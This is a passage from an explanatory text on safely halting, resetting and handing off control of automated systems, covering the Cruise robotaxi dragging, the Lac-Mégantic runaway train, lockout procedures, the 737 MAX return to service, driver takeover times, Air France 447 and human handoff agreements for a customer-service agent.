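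In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco seriously injured a woman while trying to reach this condition. Koopman reconstructed the accident from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other a partly redacted technical analysis. He advises readers to assume that both show the company in the best possible light.

The woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven car in the next lane hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. It could have avoided touching her by braking immediately, but it sent the braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Its front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath.

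About a twentieth of a second later, the car began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph and stopped with a wheel on at least one of her legs, but she survived.

The robotaxi's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. It had tracked the woman only intermittently after the other car hit her and then lost her, partly because the robotaxi's body blocked its laser sensors' view of the area near the bumper. A wide-angle camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. An error in the robotaxi's map also contributed to the decision to move.

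As the car dragged the woman, her body resisted its motion and made the left front wheel spin. The software treated this as a wheel fault that prevented the car from moving accurately, and slowed the car to a stop. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

The technical report identified no hardware or software failure behind the accident. The components worked roughly as specified, but the specification was inadequate for a person under the car. Calculating failure rates would therefore not have revealed the danger.

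Waiting longer before pulling over would probably have prevented the dragging. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was pulling over. They saw a pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and heard the bumps. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car should have needed remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking the city's streets encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly.

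Stopping in place is sometimes more dangerous than moving. On a motorway at night, another driver may hit a stationary car from behind, so a robotaxi with a failed sensor may be safer leaving its lane. After a collision with something that might be a person, however, moving can make an injury much worse, while waiting on a 25 mph city street mostly delays traffic. Koopman's rule is that the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who may be underneath. A person has to check under the car if its sensors do not cover that area.

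Emergency crews arrived eight minutes after the collision and asked the remote assistants to keep the stopped car in place while they freed the woman. A bystander had called them, and Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise had. Cruise's incident team first labelled the accident a minor collision, and more than six hours passed before its crisis managers received a message saying plainly that the car had moved with the woman underneath.

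Cruise also had to decide whether to keep its other robotaxis, which ran on similar software, on the road. It kept them running, and its chief executive called the accident an "extremely rare event". California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's permits three weeks later. The department said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when they met the day after the accident, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Outsiders can judge whether a fleet is safe to run only if the company gives them the full record of what went wrong.

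### The runaway train at Lac-Mégantic

A state that is safe when a system stops may no longer be safe two hours later. On 5 July 2013, a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stopped for the night at Nantes, Quebec, on a slope about 7 miles (12 km) uphill from the town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer, who was working alone, secured the train and took a taxi to a hotel. Another engineer was to continue the trip in the morning. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Runaway and main-track derailment* (2014) explains why the train rolled away after he left.

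The train had three kinds of brake. The automatic brakes acted on every car and came on when the air pressure in the train's brake pipe dropped. The independent brakes acted only on the locomotives and used compressed air to press against the wheels, so they weakened as air leaked out. The hand brakes needed no air, but somebody had to tighten them one by one.

The engineer set seven hand brakes, released the automatic brakes and checked that the train stayed still. He should have released the independent brakes as well, but he left them on. The train needed about 146,700 pounds of braking force to hold still on the slope. The hand brakes supplied 48,600 pounds, about a third of that, and the independent brakes supplied another 215,500. The train passed the test only because one locomotive was still running and supplying compressed air.

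That locomotive had been smoking heavily, and the engineer and a traffic controller had agreed to deal with it in the morning. It caught fire after the engineer left. Firefighters shut it down just before midnight and switched off its electrical breakers, in line with railway instructions. The railway sent a track foreman with no experience of operating locomotives, and nobody started another locomotive. The controller on duty knew no locomotive was running but assumed the hand brakes were sufficient.

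Air then leaked out at about 1 pound per square inch (psi) a minute. The independent brakes had to contribute at least 98,100 pounds of force to hold the train. An hour after the firefighters had shut down the engine, the pressure in the brake cylinders had fallen from about 70 psi to 27. The brakes then contributed only 97,400 pounds, and the train began to roll. It reached 65 mph (105 km/h) and derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic. About 6 million litres of oil spilled, fire and explosions destroyed 40 buildings, and 47 people died.

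The designers of the automatic brakes made them ignore slow losses of pressure so that ordinary fluctuations would not stop trains. The leak would have had to be about three times as fast to set off the brakes, which would then probably have held the train until morning, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada. The brakes had no trigger that responded to low pressure regardless of how slowly it fell.

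Other defences were also unavailable. Switching off the breakers would normally have applied the brakes, but the wiring of a safety device on that locomotive prevented this. Two of the other locomotives could have restarted themselves when the pressure dropped, but the engineer had shut them down, unaware of an instruction to leave them running. The siding beside the train had a derail, a device that forces runaway cars off the rails, but the train was on the main track.

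Investigators concluded that between 18 and 26 hand brakes would have held the train without the air brakes. The railway's chart called for at least nine. In a trial with a similar train, shutting down four locomotives and setting seven hand brakes took 9 minutes and 20 seconds, compared with 17 minutes and 20 seconds with 18 hand brakes. The engineer may not have thought the extra eight minutes necessary, because trains he had secured in this way had never moved. But a locomotive had always been running on those nights, so they didn't show whether the hand brakes alone would hold a train.

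In December 2011, an engineer in northern Quebec used the emergency brakes to stop an iron ore train on a steep slope, then secured it with hand brakes. The train began to move an hour later and ran away, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Defective brakes, inadequate inspections led to freight train runaway in northern Quebec* (2013). The Board published this warning less than six months before the Lac-Mégantic disaster.

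The locomotives were still a hazard after the derailment. They had broken away from the tank cars and stopped on an upward slope beyond the town centre. As the hot wheels and brake shoes cooled, the hand brakes lost some of their grip. About 90 minutes after the derailment, during the evacuation, the front group of locomotives rolled back towards the town and struck the others. Railway officials then tightened the hand brakes.

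### Canada's rules for securing trains

Transport Canada, the federal transport department, tightened the rules with emergency directives and then a revised Rule 112 on securing trains, which took effect in October 2015. Transport Canada (2015) described the revision as "multiple layers of defence". According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation R14-04*, a train of 10,000 to 14,000 tons on a 1 percent slope, for example, needs 26 hand brakes, plus those on the leading locomotives. The Lac-Mégantic train weighed about 10,290 tons and stood on a 0.92 percent slope. The rule also requires a second employee to confirm that the crew has applied the brakes and, in many places, another physical form of securement.

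The board still considers this inadequate. In March 2026 it rated the government's response "Satisfactory in Part", the same rating as in 2016, when it noted that runaways had risen from 30 in 2014 to 42 in 2015. It argues that people will sometimes misapply even a clear rule, so trains also need physical defences that do not rely on air brakes, which leak at unpredictable rates.

Transport Canada replied that those figures included cars that rolled away while staff were assembling trains in yards, and others that a derail had stopped as intended. This is a fair objection to judging the new rule by the totals, because the rule mainly covers unattended trains. But it does not address the board's point about human error, since the Lac-Mégantic engineer had also broken existing instructions.

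A further defence is roll-away protection, which brakes a locomotive automatically if it starts to move unintentionally. It responds to the movement itself, whether the cause is a leak, a weak hand brake or a mistake. Global Railway Review's *Canada's Minister of Transport announces updated rail safety rules* reports that Canada has since set performance standards for roll-away protection. The protection can still fail. In a 2016 incident, a train crept about 80 feet before stopping because it had not worked as expected.

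Other rules deal with who can release a train and when. Transport Canada's *Canadian Rail Operating Rules* require crews to lock the cab of an engine left unattended outside a staffed yard. Crews must also remove the reverser, the handle that sets the direction of travel, except in some freezing weather. At Nantes the cab was unlocked and the reverser lay on the seat, but investigators found no evidence that an intruder had entered.

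After an emergency stop on a slope steeper than 1.8 percent, crews must set the hand brakes before they try to restore the air brakes. Restoring the air pressure releases the automatic brakes, and for a moment the hand brakes could be all that holds the train, so the crew first proves that they work. A train of 11,000 tons would need between 50 and 68 hand brakes, depending on the slope, and the crew is not allowed to count the braking force of the locomotives.

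### Reset, restart and lockout

A machine should not restart when power returns after a cut, just as a reset does not restart it. If a saw started when the electricity came back, it could injure someone who had reached in to clear the blade. Designers therefore make such machines wait for a new start command.

A separate start command does not protect a mechanic inside a large press from a colleague who resets the stop and starts the press without looking inside. The US workplace safety regulation OSHA 1910.147 addresses this danger through lockout, in which the mechanic disconnects the machine from its energy supply and fits a personal padlock to keep it disconnected.

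For the press, the mechanic first tells the operators and shuts the machine down normally. The mechanic then opens the electrical disconnect switch, closes any valves that supply pressure, and locks each of them. Energy may remain inside, for example in compressed springs, charged capacitors or the raised ram, so the mechanic drains the hydraulic pressure and props up the ram. Finally, the mechanic checks that the isolation has worked, typically by pressing the start button and confirming that nothing happens. If dangerous energy could build up again during the work, somebody has to keep checking, which nobody did at Nantes.

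Tagout uses a warning tag instead of a lock. The tag does not physically prevent anyone from operating the switch, so the regulation generally allows tags alone only where the equipment cannot be locked or the employer can show that tags protect workers equally well.

Before the press can run again, staff check that the tools are out, the parts are back in place and everybody is clear. The worker who fitted the lock is normally the one who removes it. When six people are working on the press, each fits a lock, and it cannot start until all six have taken theirs off. The keys stay with the workers who could be crushed rather than with production managers, who may be under pressure to restart.

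If a worker goes home with the key, the employer may remove the lock, but only after verifying that the worker has left the site and making reasonable efforts to contact them. The employer must also make sure the worker knows about the removal before starting work again. The regulation exempts some minor adjustments during normal production if they are routine, repetitive and integral to the work, and if other measures protect the worker. Without such an exemption, a ten-second adjustment might require several minutes of isolation, and many workers would probably skip the isolation.

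Software updates for robots need a similar separation. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical AI* that a newly trained version of a robot's control model must be validated before release, and that releasing it does not by itself activate it on a robot. Someone can therefore approve an update while a robot is in use and activate the update later, when the area is clear.

### Returning the Boeing 737 MAX to service

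A padlock protects people around one machine while somebody repairs it, but if the design is faulty, every other machine of that design remains dangerous. The authority that halted the machines then has to decide what would prove the whole fleet safe. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, which lasted 20 months in the United States, went through five stages: halt, investigation, correction, validation and conditional return.

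After a Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) only told airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the suspected fault. It did not ground that aircraft model until March 2019, after an Ethiopian Airlines crash had brought the death toll to 346.

MCAS, the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes, could push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. In each crash, that sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

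Boeing made false activations less likely by changing the software to compare both sensors and keep MCAS inactive if they disagreed. To give pilots a way to survive a false activation, it also limited MCAS to acting once for each high reading, with little enough force that pilots could counter it by pulling back on the controls.

To validate the changes, FAA pilots flew the modified aircraft in mid-2020, and crews from several countries tried out the proposed training. The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020. This was in effect the reset, and each aircraft still had to meet its own conditions before restarting. Airlines had to install the new software, separate certain wires, test the sensors and fly each aircraft once without passengers. Pilots had to train in a simulator. The first American passenger flight followed at the end of December.

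Other regulators made their own decisions. Europe's regulator approved the aircraft's return to service in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. Separate reviews delay a return that may already be safe, but they also offer protection if the first regulator has missed something. That protection was relevant here because the FAA had also certified the original design.

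Perez writes that rules for stopping AI systems rarely set conditions for resuming, and contrasts them with the staged return of two Anthropic models in the summer of 2026. Aviation's procedure is a useful model, but it requires proof only that known faults have been fixed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and American investigators found that four bolts meant to secure it were missing. The earlier software correction was unrelated to those bolts. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and let each return only after an inspection of its panels.

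## Handing control to a person within seconds

Airlines could keep the 737 MAX on the ground while regulators decided whether it was safe, but when automation reaches its limits in a moving car or aircraft, the driver or pilot may have only seconds to take control. They are already at the controls, but may be reading or thinking about something else.

A takeover has a time budget. The system must detect the problem and alert the person, who must then pay attention, understand what is happening and act, all before the hazard arrives:

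detection + alert + attention + understanding + action < time until the hazard

The time needed for action includes the time the vehicle takes to respond. Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, and a broken-down lorry comes within range of its sensors 250 metres ahead. At that speed the car would reach the lorry in 6.9 seconds, but it needs 109 metres to stop under firm braking at 6 m/s². The brakes therefore have to come on within the first 141 metres, which the car covers in 3.9 seconds. If the system needs half a second to recognise the lorry and sound an alert, the driver has 3.4 seconds to look up, understand the situation and press the pedal.

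A driver who takes over in 2.7 seconds, about the average in experiments, stops 26 metres short of the lorry. One who takes 5 seconds hits it at about 94 km/h. At 60 km/h, the same sensors would give the driver 13.6 seconds before having to brake, because the car approaches more slowly and needs less distance to stop.

### UN Regulation 157

Automated lane keeping lets a car steer, accelerate and brake on motorway-type roads without further commands from the driver. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving it. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h.

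The regulation does not leave the broken-down lorry to the driver. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which it operates, and if a collision is imminent, it must brake as hard as necessary or swerve. The takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, is for conditions in which the system cannot continue, such as a motorway exit, bad weather or missing lane markings. The system keeps driving while it waits for an answer:

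| Time after the request begins | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal, adds a sound or a vibration, and turns off any entertainment on the car's screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |

In the minimum-risk manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s², to reach a minimal risk condition. A system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. Afterwards the car may not move off without manual input, and the driver has to restart the engine before using the system again.

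If an event is known in advance, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before it, even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in the first ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². The request must therefore come at least 524 metres before the event, unless the car slows down while waiting for a response. At 60 km/h, 201 metres would be enough.

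A sudden severe failure, such as the loss of the power supply or a fault in an essential control unit, can remove this margin. The system may then start the manoeuvre immediately, and the regulation allows for the possibility that the system can no longer meet the other requirements. The driver may have to take over a damaged car with far less than ten seconds' notice.

Under the regulation, if the driver takes hold of the wheel after a request, the system may switch off only once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This check makes it less likely that a driver will grab the wheel while still looking at a phone and find that the car has stopped steering. A driver holding the wheel can also take over by steering or braking firmly enough.

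### The 2026 rules on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They are a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own laws, and a parallel UN regulation, No. 185, for approving vehicles. No. 185 is not yet in force. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, a period that runs into 2027.

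The new rules cover both systems that rely on a person to take over and systems that do not. A system that relies on a person must check that the person is ready before it hands over control, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", which proposed guidance describes as a full stop with the parking brake on, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes clarifying that both types must aim to stop in a safe place, so having a driver on board would not excuse stopping somewhere less safe.

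Approval works differently than under Regulation 157. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained that the new rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests and more on monitoring after sale and a safety case, which is a manufacturer's reasoned argument that its system is safe. This makes it easier to approve designs that nobody foresaw. But an argument that drivers of a particular car need only eight seconds is harder to check than a ten-second limit, because it depends on how well the manufacturer has studied those drivers.

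### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from the takeover request, or the event that called for a takeover, to the driver's first intervention. The 520 average times reported for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

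Comparisons within the same study show what made drivers faster or slower:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| A second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
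| A request with sound instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and sound come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers react more slowly but are also more cautious and take over sooner than they need to.

Many drivers can be too late even when the average takeover time is below the limit. Suppose that takeover times in one situation average 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, the lopsided curve typical of reaction times. With the 3.4 seconds available in the lorry example, the average driver would stop in time, but about 22 percent of drivers would be too late. With ten seconds, only about one in 2,000 would be too late.

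Even that figure is probably too optimistic, because a smooth curve does not allow for a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues point out that these extreme cases, not the average, determine the risk of a crash. The published averages also leave out participants who never reacted. The researchers therefore decline to derive a safe time budget from their results, but they cite an earlier review that considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered ten seconds adequate.

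The studies date from 2000 to 2018, before Regulation 157 took effect, and only five used a real car. In most, participants went through several conditions, so many had recent practice. A commuter who has not had to take over in months is more like a participant facing a first takeover, who takes about a second longer.

### Acting before understanding

A takeover time is weak evidence that the driver has understood the situation. In several of the studies, drivers counted as having taken over once they had turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. Drivers can do either by reflex, but to change lanes safely, they also need time to check how fast the cars behind are approaching and whether the next lane is free.

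Some experiments found that drivers with little time or a demanding mental task responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. When they had more time, drivers generally took longer and drove better afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers use the extra seconds to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. A manufacturer that tried to minimise takeover time could therefore encourage worse takeovers. A better measure would be how close the car came to a collision after the driver took over.

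### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings stopped agreeing with one another, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit for a rest break a few minutes earlier, so the two co-pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand, at night, at about 35,000 feet. This account comes from the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau.

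Within about two seconds, one of the pilots announced that he had the controls, which was a fast takeover by the measure used in the driving studies. But he then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet while losing speed. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to keep it flying.

The cockpit screens showed which systems had switched off, but they displayed no warning that the airspeed readings were unreliable, and no instrument showed the angle at which the wings met the air. The loss of valid readings had also switched the flight controls to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, so flying errors were more dangerous than the co-pilots were used to.

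A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. It then stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the data as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning came back, so the correct action looked like a mistake.

The aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died. The captain had returned after about a minute and a half, but the aircraft was already falling and he still had to work out what was wrong. The BEA concluded that the crew had probably never understood that they had simply lost their airspeed readings.

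The procedure for this problem was to set a nose angle and engine thrust known to keep the aircraft flying safely without a speed reading. Neither co-pilot had practised this procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. The speed readings were valid again after about a minute, so the crew needed to do very little, but they had to recognise the problem before their own actions made it much worse.

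### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this difficulty 26 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about process plants. She argued that designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator's remaining job is to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

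People are poorly suited to both monitoring an automated system and taking over from it. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over requires skill, which declines because automation leaves operators without practice. Yet the operator will probably need more skill than usual, since the machine has handed over because something is wrong. Bainbridge added that an automatic system may compensate for a growing fault, hiding it until it is too large to control.

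Operators also need to know how the process has been behaving. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's current state. A driver who has been watching a film while the car drives itself has only seconds to understand the traffic.

The argument explains why takeovers go badly, but it does not prove that automation makes a system more dangerous overall. Suppose an airline's crews face 100 dangerous situations a year and mishandle 1 percent of them, which causes one accident. Automation then safely handles 95 of them, and the crews, now out of practice, mishandle 10 percent of the other five. Their error rate is ten times higher, but accidents have fallen to one every two years. Automation would make the airline less safe only if the crews mishandled more than 20 percent of the remaining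 situations, or if it caused new accidents of its own.

Bainbridge's argument is strongest for a system that works well enough that people stop practising but fails often enough that they still have to step in. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

### Monitoring, training and earlier requests

Driver monitoring can reduce the number of extremely late responses, which cause much of the danger. Under Regulation 157, the system must ask the driver to take over if they unbuckle the seat belt or leave the seat for more than a second. It also checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it hasn't detected at least two different signs in the last 30 seconds, it starts a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must ask the driver to take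 over.

These limits still leave a gap, because a driver could fall asleep just after passing both checks. If the manufacturer used the full time allowed, 30 seconds could pass before the warning, then 15 before the request and another 10 before the car began to stop. In those 55 seconds, a car at 130 km/h travels almost 2 km. This delay is tolerable while the automation is working, but not if a severe failure happens during that time. Cameras also cannot detect whether a driver who is looking at the road understands the situation.

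Training helps with faults that instructors can foresee. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, which suggests that even a little practice helps, although the improvement may not last for months. After the Air France accident, the BEA recommended regular training in handling stalls manually, including at high altitude. Bainbridge argued that instructors can't simulate faults nobody has imagined, so operators also need general strategies for working out what is wrong. She suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Airlines can schedule such practice, but motorists have no employer to require it.

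An earlier request gives drivers more time to understand the situation. Requesting early is easy for a motorway exit, because the exit is on the map. For a hazard the car has to detect, each extra second of warning at 130 km/h requires another 36 metres of sensor range. The car could instead ask on weaker evidence, but this would produce more unnecessary requests, and drivers who get many of those may stop taking them seriously. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors, or cars that warn one another about hazards.

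### Designs that need no takeover

The remaining option is to build a system that can always reach a safe state by itself. A person may still take over, but safety does not depend on it. Since 2022, a European Union regulation published on EUR-Lex has allowed manufacturers to sell fully automated vehicles for specific uses in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. Driverless fleets still need remote staff to deal with stopped vehicles, but those staff do not have to take control within three seconds.

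An aircraft cannot pull over, but its automation could still avoid an abrupt handoff. When the airspeed readings failed on Air France 447, the aircraft still had valid data on its nose angle and engine thrust. Software could have held both steady while alerting the pilots to what had failed. That would have given them time to understand the problem before they touched the controls.

Such designs require more backup equipment, because the steering, brakes and computers must keep working long enough after a fault to stop the vehicle. They also make the designers responsible for rare, difficult situations that drivers used to handle. Cruise's robotaxi needed nobody at the wheel, but its designers had not adequately provided for a person trapped underneath. A driver who felt the impact might have kept the car still and got out to look.

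## Naming in advance who receives the work

A driver or pilot who takes over from automation is already at the controls, but most other automated work passes to someone in another room or organisation, who may be busy, off duty or unaware that anything has gone wrong. At Lac-Mégantic, the railway sent someone to the locomotive after the fire, but he was a track foreman with no experience of operating one. Organisations can avoid such mismatches by agreeing who will receive the work, and on what terms, while the system is running normally.

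### What a handoff agreement covers

Suppose an energy supplier uses a software agent to answer customers' messages. The agent can explain bills, change payment dates and issue refunds of up to $200, and people handle everything else. The handoff agreement starts with triggers the software can detect, such as a request for a larger refund or a message that mentions a smell of gas.

For each trigger, the supplier names a receiver and a deputy. It usually names a role, such as the billing clerk on duty, and keeps a rota showing who fills it, because any one person will sometimes be away. The deputy has to be free when the receiver is not, so two clerks who attend the same weekly meeting make poor deputies for each other. A message sent to a team of ten without naming anyone may get no answer, since each person can assume a colleague has replied.

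The agreement also defines what the clerk takes over. This might be one refund decision, while the agent keeps answering the customer's other questions, or it might be the whole conversation. If the supplier leaves this vague, the clerk and the agent may both reply, or neither may reply.

A state record goes with the work and lists what the customer wants, what the agent has done and what is still pending. If the agent has paid a refund but not yet told the customer, a clerk without the record may pay it again. The clerk also needs the authority to finish the job, since someone who can approve only $250 cannot settle a request for $300.

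Acceptance is the act by which the receiver takes on responsibility. Software can confirm that a message arrived or that somebody opened it, but neither proves that anyone is dealing with it. Until the receiver accepts, the sender remains responsible. The agreement therefore sets a deadline for accepting, after which the request goes to the deputy, and a default in case the deputy does not accept either. For the energy supplier, it might look like this:

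| Trigger | Receiver | Deputy | Time for each to accept | If neither accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer smells gas | Emergency call handler | Second emergency call centre | 20 seconds | A recording gives the public emergency number |
| Customer who uses a breathing machine is about to lose power over an unpaid bill | Vulnerable-customer team | Duty manager | 10 minutes | The supplier postpones the disconnection |
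| Refund above $200 | Billing clerk | Billing supervisor | One working day | The refund waits, and the customer gets a new date |
| The agent's AI model is unavailable | Duty manager, who can switch to a backup model | Technician on call | 5 minutes | The desk closes to new messages and shows a phone number |

The defaults differ because waiting is harmless in some cases and dangerous in others. A refund can wait overnight. Cutting power to a breathing machine could kill someone, so the power stays on unless a human decides otherwise. With a gas leak, even 40 seconds may be too long, so the agent tells the customer to leave the building at once, before anyone has accepted the handoff.

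The deadlines also have to pass before the harm would occur. The vulnerable-customer team and the duty manager have 10 minutes each, so this trigger must occur at least 20 minutes before the disconnection.

### Acceptance in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers follow a strict version of the acceptance rule. Each controller is responsible for the aircraft in one block of airspace, called a sector. As an aircraft nears the edge of the sector, its controller sends an electronic handoff request, and the aircraft's label flashes on the next controller's screen. The first controller tells the pilot to change to the new radio frequency only after the next controller accepts with a keystroke. If the next controller is too busy to accept, the first has to keep the aircraft out of the new sector, for example by having it circle.

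Keeping the sender responsible until someone accepts the work prevents a gap in which each controller believes the other is responsible. But the sender can't keep working if a fire forces an evacuation before anyone accepts.

On 26 September 2014, a contractor set fire to communications equipment at Chicago Center, the air traffic control centre in Aurora, Illinois, that directed high-altitude flights over parts of several Midwestern states. The controllers had to leave and could not hand over their sectors in the usual way. Plans for losing a centre already existed, and neighbouring centres in Cleveland, Indianapolis, Kansas City and Minneapolis took over the airspace.

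No aircraft crashed, but airlines cancelled about 2,000 flights that day. Although the neighbouring centres could keep aircraft safely apart, they lacked some of Chicago's radio links and its automatic flight data. Controllers therefore had to pass on many flight details by hand and could handle far fewer aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration sent Chicago's controllers to the other centres to help, and Chicago Center returned to service on 13 October, after two and a half weeks. The US transport department's inspector general later judged the contingency plans insufficient.

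### The I-PASS study of hospital handoffs

Hospital doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift, so hospitals are a good place to measure whether a better handoff prevents harm. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) studied nine hospitals that taught junior doctors on children's wards a standard handoff method called I-PASS. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the main points so that both doctors can notice a misunderstanding before the outgoing doctor leaves.

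The researchers collected data at each hospital for six months, introduced the method over the next six months, and then collected data for another six months at the same time of year as the first period. Nurses searched the records for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
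|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% lower |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% lower |
| Harm from treatment without any error | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

The hospitals therefore had about one fewer case of preventable harm for every 71 admissions. Handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4. The last row of the table helps check whether staff had merely become worse at finding harm in the records. If they had, cases of harm that involved no error would probably have fallen as well.

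The study had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their old methods over the same period, so other improvements may account for part of the change. The hospitals started at three different times, which makes it less likely that a single outside event caused the result. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, but medication errors did not fall overall. The two doctors initially agreed on only about 70 percent of classifications.

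Besides adopting the five I-PASS headings, the hospitals ran workshops and role-playing sessions, observed handoffs and gave the doctors feedback. The study cannot separate the effects of these measures, so an organisation that only copies the headings onto a form cannot assume its errors will fall by 23 percent.

Later research gives more reason for caution. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handoffs and found that eight of nine elements were still better after 18 months. They found no significant change in outcomes such as readmissions, though these may be too rare, or depend too little on handoffs, for the study to detect an effect. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* identifies staff compliance as the I-PASS method's most evident weakness, and cites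 a 2016 study in which an electronic tool raised compliance from 73 to 96 percent. Automated systems have an advantage here because their designers can make the software fill in the record every time.

### When many systems need help at once

A receiver who can handle one handoff may be unable to handle fifty. Suppose 20 people answer questions from a fleet of driverless cars, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 40 questions a minute. On a normal evening 16 arrive each minute, so the staff are busy only 40 percent of the time. Then a power cut raises the number to 52 a minute for an hour. The queue grows by 12 cars a minute:

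| Minutes after the power cut | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that joins now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 3 minutes |
| 30 | 360 | 9 minutes |
| 60 (arrivals return to normal) | 720 | 18 minutes |
| 75 | 360 | 9 minutes |
| 90 | 0 | None |

Demand exceeded capacity by only 30 percent, yet the wait reached 18 minutes, and the queue took half an hour to clear after the surge ended. Delays could be worse in practice, since waiting cars may block others, which then need help too.

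Six more people would have been enough to stop the queue from growing. If ten people on call needed 20 minutes to start work, the queue would reach 240 by then and take another 30 minutes to clear. The company could also withdraw a third of its cars, which would cut the questions to about 35 a minute, a rate the original staff could handle. A rule to start withdrawing cars once the expected wait reached one minute would take effect after a little over three minutes.

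Staff can also change the order in which they answer questions. If one question in twenty comes from a car blocking an ambulance or a fire station, staff can answer those questions first with almost no delay. The other cars would wait slightly longer.

Queues form even when average demand is below capacity, because questions tend to arrive in clusters. For one person answering questions that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, a standard formula gives the average wait:

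average wait = average answering time × u / (1 − u)

Here *u* is the share of time the person is busy. If an answer takes 30 seconds on average, the wait is 30 seconds at 50 percent, 2 minutes at 80 percent and 9.5 minutes at 95 percent. Waits are shorter when several people share a queue, but they still rise steeply as everyone gets close to being busy all the time. A manager who cuts staff because they seem idle half the time may remove the capacity needed for an emergency.

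### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

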